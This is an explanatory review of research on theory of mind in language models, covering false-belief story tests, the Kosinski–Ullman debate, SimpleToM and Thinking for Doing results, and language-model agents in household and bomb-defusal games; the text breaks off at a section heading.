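# Belief reasoning and theory of mind in language models that make decisions for agents

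## Theory of mind, and language models that choose an agent's actions

Language models, which are trained to continue text, now also choose actions for robots, game characters and software agents. Many of these agents work with a partner who has not seen everything they have. For example, a robot and a person are getting a house ready for dinner. The person puts a cup on the dining table and goes into another room. While the person is away, the robot clears some space and moves the cup to a kitchen shelf. The person still has to fill the cup, which the robot cannot do, and the two cannot communicate. When the person comes back for the cup, they will look on the dining table. The robot can carry on with the plates, or it can first put the cup back there.

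Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, set household tasks of this sort for a simulated robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own language model. The robot can move about, open and close things, and carry objects. The human can do all this and also clean, fill, pour and operate power switches, so the robot needs the human's help with any task that requires one of those actions.

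Whether the robot fetches the cup depends on whether the model controlling it accounts for what the person believes. Researchers want to know if a model does this without training on the task and, if so, how much of the skill comes from general knowledge the model already had.

### True beliefs, false beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend, and to use that understanding. Their best-known test of it is a short scene with two dolls, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith named Sally–Anne in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

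Sally will look in the basket because she has a false belief that the marble is there. Leslie (2000) notes that this prediction depends on both her belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it. The same goes for the robot at dinner time. If the person no longer needed the cup, their mistake about where it is would require no action.

If Anne moves the marble while Sally watches, Sally has a true belief and will look in the box. Testers need both the true-belief and false-belief versions because a child or program that always names the place where Sally first put the marble will pass the false-belief version without tracking what Sally saw, but will fail the true-belief version.

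Questions about belief also differ in how many levels of belief they involve. A first-order belief is what someone believes about the world, and a second-order belief is what someone believes another person believes. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of tests and methods by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), classifies "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as a second-order one.

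In the plain story both questions have the same answer, the basket, so a proper second-order test needs a twist in the plot. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, describe one with a brother, a sister and some chocolate. With Sally and Anne in the parts, it runs like this. Sally happens to pass the window and sees Anne move the marble to the box, and Anne does not notice her. Later, with both of them out of the room, a third person finds the marble and puts it on a shelf. Each level of reasoning now leads to a different place:

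| Question | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Zero-order | On the shelf |
| Where will Sally look for it? | First-order | In the box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look for it? | Second-order | In the basket |

Without the move to the shelf, "the box" would be the right answer to both of the easier questions, so a tester who got "the box" in reply to the second-order question could not tell whether the answerer had ignored everyone's beliefs or had stopped at first-order beliefs.

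A mistaken second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes, can spoil a plan even when everyone has the facts right. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, a study of children with autism, contains a story in which two characters see an ice-cream van in the park. Each then hears separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. Both know where the van is, but if one of them wanted to find the other, she would go to the wrong place, the park, because she would think the other still believed the van was there.

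### How a language model comes to control an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a program has to stand between it and the world. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, break a turn into steps:

1. The program turns the state of the game into an observation *o*, a piece of text.
2. It inserts the observation into a prompt template *T*, a standing text with a gap in it, which gives the full prompt *q* = *T*(*o*).
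3. The model produces a completion *c*, sampling it from the probabilities that it assigns to possible continuations of *q*.
4. A parser *ψ* extracts the action from the completion, *a* = *ψ*(*c*). If the parser finds no valid action, a fallback rule applies, such as making no move or a random one.
5. The environment carries out *a* together with the other players' actions and moves to a new state, and the loop starts again with a new observation.

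Observations typically describe the scene and list the objects at hand. According to *EnvRL* (2026), the actions are text commands that the model usually picks from a list of those the environment currently allows. An episode is one run of the loop, from the starting state until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

Here is an invented example of a turn in the format of Szlatincsán and colleagues. The observation lists the information available to the robot: `cup_1` is on `shelf_2`, two plates are on `table_0`, and the person is "Acting in another room". The model first writes a line of reasoning, perhaps that the person still has to fill the cup and last saw it on the table. Then it writes an action, `Navigate[shelf_2]`. The program steers the robot to the shelf through a long series of small movements, while the person continues their own work. When the robot arrives, the program adds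 a new observation that places it at the shelf, and the model chooses its next action, `Pick[cup_1]`. Writing out reasoning before each action is a common method called ReAct.

A language-model agent consists of a model and the program around it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes an agent's behaviour to the base model and the scaffold, which covers the prompting strategy, the memory and the rules for calling tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) uses "harness" for much the same thing.

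Working out what someone believes can require a record of earlier events. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model itself as a function without memory, which can know about earlier turns only through the prompt. The household agents have a scaffold that appends every observation, line of reasoning and action to a growing history. Dilkes and colleagues build each prompt from the current observation alone. This loses little information in their two games, Snake and Frozen Lake, because the text describes the whole board every time. The same design would fail in the dinner scene, because a robot that saw only the present state of the house would have no record that the person put the cup on the table, and so could not predict where they will look for it.

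### Partial observation

An agent works under partial observation when it perceives only part of its situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single agent in this position cannot see the true state, so it has to base its next action on its full history of observations, actions and rewards. When there are two agents, each has a different history.

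Beliefs matter when the partners can't both see everything all the time. If they could, neither would be wrong about where the cup was, and the robot could predict the person's path from the cup's position alone. An observer could not tell a robot that tracked the person's beliefs from one that tracked only the cup. With a wall between the partners, the two robots would make different predictions, because the one that tracked only the cup would expect the person at the shelf even if the person didn't know the cup was there.

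The household simulation shows how a false belief arises mechanically. Each agent *i* keeps a map of the objects it knows about, *g*, and updates it at every time step *t* by the rule

*g*<sub>*i,t*</sub> = *U*(*g*<sub>*i,t*−1</sub>, *p*<sub>*i,t*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i,t*</sub> stands for the objects in that agent's own field of view, and *U* writes their current positions over the old entries. An object out of view keeps its old entry. The person's map still has the cup on the dining table, since nothing has overwritten that entry, just as Sally's would still have the marble in the basket. The robot's own map can go stale in the same way whenever the person moves something out of its sight.

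Szlatincsán and colleagues took their tasks from the PARTNR benchmark. PARTNR already had a setting with partial observation, but there the robot also received everything the human perceived. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage so that each agent depended on its own view.

An agent can be uncertain about a partner even under full observation. In rock-paper-scissors, both players see every past move, but neither knows what the other intends to play next. Such games can test how well an agent anticipates behaviour, but neither player can be mistaken about where something is.

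### Zero-shot play, and learning within an episode

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it learns. Here, a pre-trained language model is one that was trained on large amounts of text for general use, but not on the task in question. In zero-shot testing, the model gets instructions but no task-specific training or worked examples. Few-shot testing adds a few worked examples to the prompt without changing the weights. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model on data from the task.

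A model can adapt during an episode even though its weights are fixed. By the thirtieth turn, the prompt may contain twenty-nine turns of the partner's behaviour, and the model can use patterns in them, such as the partner going to the kitchen first every time. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the history stays in the prompt, so it is lost when a new episode begins with an empty history. A zero-shot agent can therefore play better late in an episode than early on.

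"Zero-shot" means something different in "zero-shot coordination", where an agent meets a partner it has never played with before but may well have trained on the game itself for a long time.

### Generalists, specialists and prompts written for the task

A generalist agent is a general-purpose model that plays a task without being tuned for it. A specialist agent has been trained, programmed or prompted specifically for one task. Training is the clearest case. Dilkes and colleagues took a language model with three billion weights and trained it further on their two games. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead uses a neural network that learns to infer a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The network receives an observation and outputs a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion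 from the onion pile. It learns by comparing these probabilities with correct labels from the game. Such a network may be excellent at inferring intentions in Overcooked, but its list doesn't include intentions involving objects from other tasks, such as cups or marbles.

Prompts are harder to classify. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) gives an example with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The model plays Marie, who is to act as if she knows which of two boxes holds a treasure, and faces a player who does not know. Besides the rules, the prompt contains a definition of theory of mind, an instruction to help or perhaps mislead the other player depending on Marie's feelings towards them, and an instruction to reason about both players' theory of mind before answering. The model's weights are unchanged and the prompt includes no worked example of the game. But the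 designers have told the model to do the reasoning that a test of unprompted theory of mind is meant to detect, so they deserve part of the credit for a good move.

Every agent needs the rules to play, so including them in the prompt is not enough to make an agent a specialist. One reasonable way to separate generalists from specialists follows from how Dilkes and colleagues organise their prompts. They put the game's rules and goals in the observation, while the template holds only general instructions for laying out the reasoning and formatting the answer, which would suit any game. An agent with such a prompt is still a generalist. Advice on how to win, or on whose beliefs to track, makes it more of a specialist.

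Some cases are hard to classify. In one condition, Szlatincsán and colleagues had the model predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. That instruction would suit almost any task with a partner, but it also gives the model a step it might not have taken unprompted. Comparing agents that differ in only one part is more useful than arguing over the label. As *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* explains, if the environment and tools are held constant, a difference in behaviour must come from the base model or the scaffold.

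### Two explanations of good play

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that are both called theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to state or predict correctly what another agent believes or will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose actions that suit what another agent believes or does. A model that writes that a person will look for a cup on the table, and then leaves the cup on the shelf, has shown only literal theory of mind. They argue that testers assume a human who can make the prediction will also use it, and they see no reason to assume the same of language models.

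Suitable actions do not prove that the model has formed any picture of the partner's mind. A robot that just puts things back where it found them would also return the cup.

Suppose the robot returns the cup every evening. It may be using knowledge carried over from text. Stories and everyday conversation often describe people looking for things where they left them, and a model that has learned to continue such texts may have learned how beliefs guide actions well enough to apply this in an unfamiliar house. Alternatively, many practice episodes, or a designer who kept adjusting the prompt, may have produced a habit that works in this particular task and involves no notion of belief. An agent's behavior can also come from both sources, as when researchers finetune a pre-trained model.

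Zero-shot testing rules out practice on a task only if the task was absent from the training text, and famous tests probably were in it. Van Duijn and colleagues report this objection to early claims that theory of mind had emerged in language models. According to the objection, the classic tests and their answers are common in the training data, so a correct reply may simply be a remembered one.

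Changing the rules is a better way to tell the explanations apart. Dilkes and colleagues made a version of Snake in which apples, worth one point each in training, subtract a point instead. A player that follows the written rules will now avoid apples, while one that has only learned to chase them will keep eating them. The equivalent change to the dinner scene would be a glass wall between the rooms, so that the person sees the robot move the cup and knows it is on the shelf. A robot that acts on the person's beliefs can then leave the cup there, while one acting out of habit will carry it back to the table.

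## Story tests: asking a model what a character believes or will do

The simplest way to test a language model for theory of mind is to give it a short story and ask what a character believes or will do. Researchers don't need a simulated environment and can score thousands of answers automatically. Most of the early evidence about theory of mind in language models came from story tests, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret it.

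### How a story test works

Most of the stories use one of two plots from child psychology. In the unexpected-transfer plot, which the Sally–Anne test uses, someone moves an object while another character is away. In the unexpected-contents plot, a container's label doesn't match its contents. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) uses both. In one of its stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, reads the label. The reader knows that the bag holds popcorn, but Sam should expect chocolate.

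A tester can add an unfinished sentence to the story and see which next word the model gives the highest probability. Kosinski gave the popcorn story three such endings. In the first, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the model has to name what she sees it is full of. The right word is "popcorn", and a model that got it wrong would have lost track of the facts. The second is "She believes that the bag is full of", and the right word is "chocolate". The third tests the same belief indirectly: Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to name what she loves eating. The right word is again "chocolate", because that is what she thinks she has found. Ullman (2023) reports in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from November 2022, gave the right words probabilities of 100%, 99% and 82%.

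A model could get the belief questions right by repeating the label, so Kosinski added true-belief versions in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). He wrote 40 new tasks, each with one false-belief scenario and three similar true-belief scenarios. Each scenario also has a reversed copy with the two key words swapped, and a model must solve all eight to pass the task. The 40 tasks use 640 prompts, 16 per task. A model that picked at random between two words would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 tries.

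### The results that started the debate

In the 2023 paper, models from before 2020 solved almost none of 40 classic false-belief tasks. The first GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of three-and-a-half-year-olds. Its January 2022 successor solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 did better still, reaching the level of nine-year-olds according to Ullman. Nobody had set out to teach these models to track beliefs, and Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of their training.

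Scores fell on the stricter battery. The same GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, again matching six-year-olds. Kosinski had changed both the stories and the scoring, so the drop does not show the effect of either change alone, but it suggests that some of GPT-3.5's earlier success came from the lack of true-belief controls.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with people on five kinds of test, using 1,907 human participants across the whole study. People and models scored close to perfect on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' behaviour in "strange stories". It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker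 doesn't know some relevant fact.

Strachan and colleagues also checked whether the models had just memorised published tests, which GPT-4's training data probably included, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote new items with the same logic but different content, and the models still scored almost perfectly on false belief. The models had therefore not just memorised the wording, but they could still have learned the plot, in which the person who was away always looks in the old place.

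### Small changes that reverse the right answer

Ullman kept the plot and changed a detail that affects what the character would believe. In one version of the popcorn story, the bag is made of transparent plastic.

In the original, the label is Sam's only evidence, so she believes it. In the altered version, she can also see the popcorn through the plastic, so she will disregard the chocolate label. The contents and label are the same as before, but the right answer is now "popcorn" because Sam can see inside. A model that has learned the usual plot instead of tracking her point of view will still answer "chocolate".

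GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% as the word for what Sam believes, but on the indirect ending it favoured the right answer, with 58% for "popcorn" and 36% for "chocolate". Ullman had at first reported a failure on the indirect ending too, but he found that an accidental double space in his prompt had made "chocolate" the likelier word. This supports his view that the model's success was fragile, but it also raises doubts about his own method, because a single wording is weak evidence of failure as well as of success.

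He made four changes to the popcorn story and four to an unexpected-transfer story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. In every case, GPT-3.5 gave the answer that had been correct for the original story.

| Change to the story | What the character should now believe | GPT-3.5's probability for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
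| Sam cannot read | No reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | In the box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | On the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | In the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99% |

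Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplication problems right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it is more likely to have memorised the small problems than to have learned 99% of multiplication.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski as saying that Ullman selected two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight true-belief scenarios that GPT-3.5 failed. Eight scenarios are a small sample, but GPT-3.5 also failed 80% of the tasks once Kosinski added true-belief scenarios of his own, so their results for that model are similar. They differ more over what to conclude when a model passes. Kosinski argued that if models pass the standard tests, then either they have theory of mind or the tests never measured it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that people judge a mind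 partly by how it produces its behaviour, so a test can be valid for children and still be poor evidence about a machine that works differently.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues systematically applied Ullman's kinds of change across Kosinski's stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 18.8% of the transparent-container items correctly. Guessing between the two words would give about 50%, so the models were usually choosing the label.

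Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, worked out which step the models were missing. Their stories have the same plot as Sam's. Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled as jam, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They added one hint at a time and sampled 20 answers per story from each model. GPT-4 scored 20% without hints. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" or stating that anyone can see inside made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to 90%.

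The last hint could have worked merely by making the story longer or by drawing attention to Anna's mind, so Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities. GPT-4 reached only 27% with a sentence of almost the same length in which Anna recognises what the label says, and 56% with one in which she visualises the contents. Most of the gain therefore came from the information that she knew what she was looking at. GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge when the story stated it, but often failed to infer that a person who looks into a clear container knows what it holds. This is a serious gap for an agent such as a household robot, whose observations may include where a person was standing but not a statement of what the person recognised.

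### What a pass or a failure measures

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement over whether models have a theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" one. A person who sees an action *A* infers a mental state *M* = *f*(*A*), where *f* is the computation the person uses. A model given the same action produces *M*′ = *f*′(*A*). Having a theory of mind can mean that the model's answers match the person's, *M* = *M*′, or that its comput
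 matches, *f* = *f*′. Most positive findings concern the answers and most negative ones bear on the computation, so both can be correct about the same model.

They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Touching its own forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Its success would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

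Hu and colleagues favour the question about computations, and they describe several ways a story test can answer it wrongly. A model can give the correct answer without tracking what a character believes. For example, if Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that she will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies may also train their models on failures that researchers have published, or on test items that researchers have typed into the models, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". Scores then rise, but the model may have learned only the answers to those items. They recommend testing open models whose weights stay fixed after the test is published. Ullman had already been reluctant to publish a generator of altered stories, because models could be trained on its output.

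In a letter titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply to Kosinski that researchers who study animals try to rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning. They ask for the same care with language models. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues built a test for a coherent model of how mental states cause behaviour, because correct answers alone do not demonstrate one.

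Hu and colleagues also give some good arguments in defense of the models' abilities. A model can fail a story test for reasons unrelated to belief reasoning. An altered story about a transparent bag requires physical reasoning as well as reasoning about belief, so a model may fail because it has trouble with transparency. The results of Pi and colleagues partly support this. The models had trouble with an everyday inference about seeing, not with the word "transparent" itself.

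The wording can also mislead. People expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant. Anyone who watched Sam find a real transparent bag could ignore the label, but someone reading the story expects the label to matter. One of Shapira's items introduces a false label with "Yet, confusingly", which prepares the reader for a confused character. The right answer depends on the character not being confused, because her boss has told her to ignore the label. Ullman's story about Mark has a similar weakness because it keeps the statement that the characters don't know what happened while they were away, which could suggest that Mark doesn't know where the cat is.

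The faux pas test shows how much the wording of one question can affect a model's score. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference, but its earlier answers had not committed to it. The results also suggested that LLaMA2, which had outscored people on the original test, might be biased towards answering that characters didn't know things.

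People also make mistakes on altered stories. Strachan and colleagues gave alterations of Ullman's kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. Much of the early criticism unfairly assumed that people would score 100%, but the models still did significantly worse than the people on the same alterations. The early results suggest that models from 2022 and 2023 could solve the standard plots but were less reliable than people when a detail changed, for reasons only partly related to belief.

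### Thinking for Doing: choosing whom to help

All the tests described so far ask about a belief or a behaviour that follows directly from it. In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) instead asked models to choose an action, in a test they call Thinking for Doing (T4D).

They started from about 500 stories in ToMi, an existing collection built from Sally–Anne templates. In one, Owen sees a suit in a cupboard and leaves, and Nathan moves it to a basket. ToMi asks where Owen will look for the suit. A program converted each story in two steps:

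1. It added a sentence to the end of the story, which states that both Owen and Nathan plan to use the suit soon. If only Owen needed it, a model could pick him without considering what anyone believed.
2. It replaced the question about Owen with a question about whom the model would most like to help by giving information. The options are all the characters in the story, plus "None of the above".

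The right choice is Owen, because he needs the suit and has a false belief about where it is. Zhou and colleagues write the original task as estimating *P*(*I* | *O*, *T*<sub>*I*</sub>), the probability of an inference *I* given the observations *O* and a question *T*<sub>*I*</sub> that asks for that inference. T4D requires estimating *P*(*A* | *O*, *T*<sub>*A*</sub>), where *A* is an action and *T*<sub>*A*</sub> asks only what to do. The model still has to infer Owen's belief, but the question no longer mentions it, so the model has to identify that inference among all the others it could draw from the story.

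| | ToMi (belief question) | T4D (action choice) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 87% | 16% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 26% |
| People | 100% | 90% |

Zhou and colleagues had 20 people each answer about 80 T4D items and counted an item as correct only if at least 19 of them agreed. The human score is the share of items that met this standard, rather than an ordinary average. More than 90% of items met it, and at least 17 people agreed on every item, so the gap between people and GPT-4 is wider than the table suggests.

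Zhou and colleagues used hints to find where the models went wrong. In one condition they told the model that the useful information concerned an object's location. In another they stated the belief outright, telling the model that Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard. Both hints raised scores a great deal. Spelling out background assumptions, such as that both containers are in the same room, helped little. The models could mostly choose well once they had the relevant inference, and could make that inference when asked, but they often did not look for it unprompted.

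Zhou and colleagues then wrote a prompt called Foresee and Reflect. It first has the model predict what each character is likely to do next and what difficulties they may meet. The model then considers whether any action available now would help with these. With this prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71%. Without the first part the score was 53%, and without the second it was 60%. When the researchers inserted irrelevant predictions, for example that Sally will go to the bedroom to sleep, the score fell to 42%, below the original 50%.

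Foresee and Reflect also helped on some other stories. On 20 faux pas stories, in which the model had to choose a character to comfort, it raised GPT-4's score from 31% to 76%. On three sets of more complicated object-moving stories, it beat the common instruction to reason step by step on two, but on the third it scored 56% and the step-by-step instruction scored 71%. Like the prompt in the treasure game, though, Foresee and Reflect comes close to telling the model what the task requires.

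T4D also lacks a control story in which everyone saw the object move and nobody needs to be told. In the conversion that Zhou and colleagues describe, the right answer is always the character who left before the object moved, so a program that always chose that character would get full marks. The models' low scores show that they had not found this shortcut, but a high score from a later model would be harder to interpret.

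### SimpleToM: awareness, behaviour and judgement

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, moved away from hidden objects altogether. Each of their stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story never mentions what Mary sees or thinks. The model has to know that nobody can see through a Pringles can. It then answers three questions:

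- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary doesn't know, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Each answer depends on the one before. The judgement question is the hardest because the model has to infer Mary's ignorance without any question that points to it.

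Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories across ten everyday situations, such as second-hand sales, medical products and locked devices. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories that three human checkers all accepted on every point, then tested 21 models on them. The newest model, GPT-5 from August 2025, appears in a later revision of the paper. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

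| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Three of these, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did better on judgement than the others, though OpenAI's earlier o1-preview beat its later GPT-5 by 20 points on both behaviour and judgement. Gu and colleagues also asked people the questions for 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy dropped much less from one question to the next than the models' did.

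The low judgement scores are too far below 50% to come from guessing. In about 85% of the stories, GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake as calling Mary's purchase unreasonable. Mary's story mentions the mould, and GPT-4o judged her as if she knew about it. The word "reasonable" could be taken to refer to the outcome, which was bad whatever Mary knew, but Gu and colleagues also tried several other wordings on three strong models, and none scored above 30% with any of them.

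Telling a model to think step by step helps only if it considers what each character knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. With a general instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 63% on behaviour and 39% on judgement. When the prompt added "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of", it scored 87% on both. When the prompt also included the model's own answer to the awareness question, it scored 94% and 95%.

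GPT-4o could therefore do each step of the reasoning, but it didn't reliably check what the character knew when the question didn't ask about it. The hints in Thinking for Doing revealed the same problem in GPT-4.

The near-perfect awareness scores may overstate how well models understand the stories. In every SimpleToM story the main character is unaware of the key fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would do well without understanding the story. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 92% on awareness but only 22% on behaviour, while a version three times its size scored 62% on awareness. A bias like the one Strachan and colleagues suspected in LLaMA2 may explain this. This explanation is less likely for the strong models, which also used the information well when reminded of it.

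Gu and colleagues call the behaviour and judgement questions "applied" theory of mind. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, all three questions still test literal theory of mind, because the model describes or predicts someone else's mind and behaviour without acting itself. Thinking for Doing comes closer to functional theory of mind because the model chooses whom to help, but it chooses only once, from a short list.

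### What a story cannot test

The question in a story test prompts the model to think about someone's beliefs, so the model doesn't have to recognise when they matter. Even SimpleToM's behaviour question, which does not mention belief, is about what a named person will do. Hu and colleagues contrast this with people, who attribute goals and feelings even to moving shapes on a screen without being asked. The robot in the dinner scene gets a list of objects and permitted commands each turn, with no question about the person. On most turns the person's beliefs don't affect what the robot should do, and nothing in the list marks the turn when they do. The story also leaves out most of what an agent would have to ignore. A two-sentence story about a can of chips contains little besides the can, the mould and the shopper, whereas the cup is one of many objects in the house.

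A wrong answer about Mary has no consequences for the model either, because the next story starts afresh whatever the model answered. If the robot leaves the cup on the shelf, the person goes to the wrong place, the task takes longer, and the robot has to decide what to do next in a situation it helped create. But returning the cup takes steps that the robot could have used on the plates. A good agent has to judge whether the person's mistake is worth correcting, while a model taking a story test never has to give anything up to answer correctly.

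## An early team test: three language-model agents defusing bombs

Researchers can also ask about beliefs during a task, when the model has to act as well as answer. Li, Chong and colleagues did this in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (December 2023), which cites the dispute between Kosinski and Ullman as a reason to look beyond story tests. Three language-model agents searched a set of rooms for bombs and answered questions after their actions about what a teammate knew. The agents had no training on the game, and the researchers compared their results with those of a team trained for it.

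### The rooms, the bombs and the cutters

The agents, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, play specialists on a search-and-rescue team. There are five bombs and five rooms, numbered 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Agents can only move between rooms directly joined by a hallway. They don't know in advance where all the bombs are or how to defuse them.

Each bomb has a sequence of coloured phases. A red-green bomb needs the red wire cutter first and then the green one. Two bombs have one phase, two have two and one has three, which makes nine phases. Each phase is worth 10 points, so a perfect score is 90. Alpha carries red and green cutters, Bravo green and blue, and Charlie blue and red, so no agent alone can defuse a bomb that uses all three colours.

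The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent can move to a room, inspect a bomb in its room to learn the sequence, or use a cutter. It can also send a message, which goes to both teammates. The game ends when the team has defused every bomb, when 30 rounds have passed, or when the agents get stuck repeating themselves.

An agent sees only the room it is in. The game also gives it the round, the score and its teammates' locations, but it can learn what they have found or done only from their messages. The prompt includes the rule that teammates will not know about a player's actions unless the player reports them. The model was therefore given the fact that teammates could be ignorant, and had to work out what each one didn't know at a given moment.

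A text interface connects the models to the game and returns an error message whenever an agent chooses an impossible action. Some of these messages contain hints. An agent that tries to use a cutter it doesn't have is advised to consider asking a teammate who has one, and an agent that uses the wrong colour on a bomb is shown the bomb's sequence. These hints make the game a little easier than it would be under its rules alone, and they may have helped prompt some of the agents' requests for help.

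Li and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (which they called ChatGPT). Each agent's prompt held the rules and the history of the last two rounds, up to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 would have no record of its sequence by round 6, unless someone had mentioned it since. This is a severe limit in a game where agents have to find bombs and come back to them with the right tool.

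### Notes that the agents rewrite as they play

To get around this limit, the researchers gave some of the GPT-4 agents a written note called a belief state. It listed the agent's role, the round and score, what the agent currently saw, where its teammates were, which rooms connected, what it knew about each bomb, who carried which cutters, and the commands it could use. The researchers wrote the first version to show the format. The model then had to update the note without instructions about what to change or when.

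Suppose all three agents start in Room 0, where they can see bomb 1. Alpha's note gives the bomb's location and lists its sequence as unknown. A turn then goes like this:

1. Alpha inspects the bomb, and the interface reports that its sequence is red.
2. The model rewrites the note. The entry for bomb 1 changes from "unknown" to "red", and the round number and the teammates' locations change too if they are out of date.
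3. With the new note in its prompt, the model chooses an action, here the red cutter, and writes a message to the team.

The change from "unknown" to "red" is the example in the paper. To see what the notes leave out, imagine that Bravo has meanwhile gone to Room 3. Bravo keeps a note of its own, and its entry for bomb 1 depends on what Alpha puts in its messages:

| Entry for bomb 1 | Alpha's note | Bravo's note if Alpha reports | Bravo's note if Alpha doesn't |
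|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| After Alpha inspects it | Red | Red | Unknown |
| After Alpha cuts the wire | Defused | Defused | Unknown |

In the last column, Bravo's information is out of date, and Bravo may walk back to Room 0 to inspect a bomb that no longer matters. Alpha could prevent this by sending Bravo one sentence. But Alpha's note doesn't include what Bravo knows, so it is the same whether or not Bravo has heard the news. The note helps Alpha remember the state of the game, but Alpha still has to work out Bravo's beliefs without it.

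### How fast each team finished

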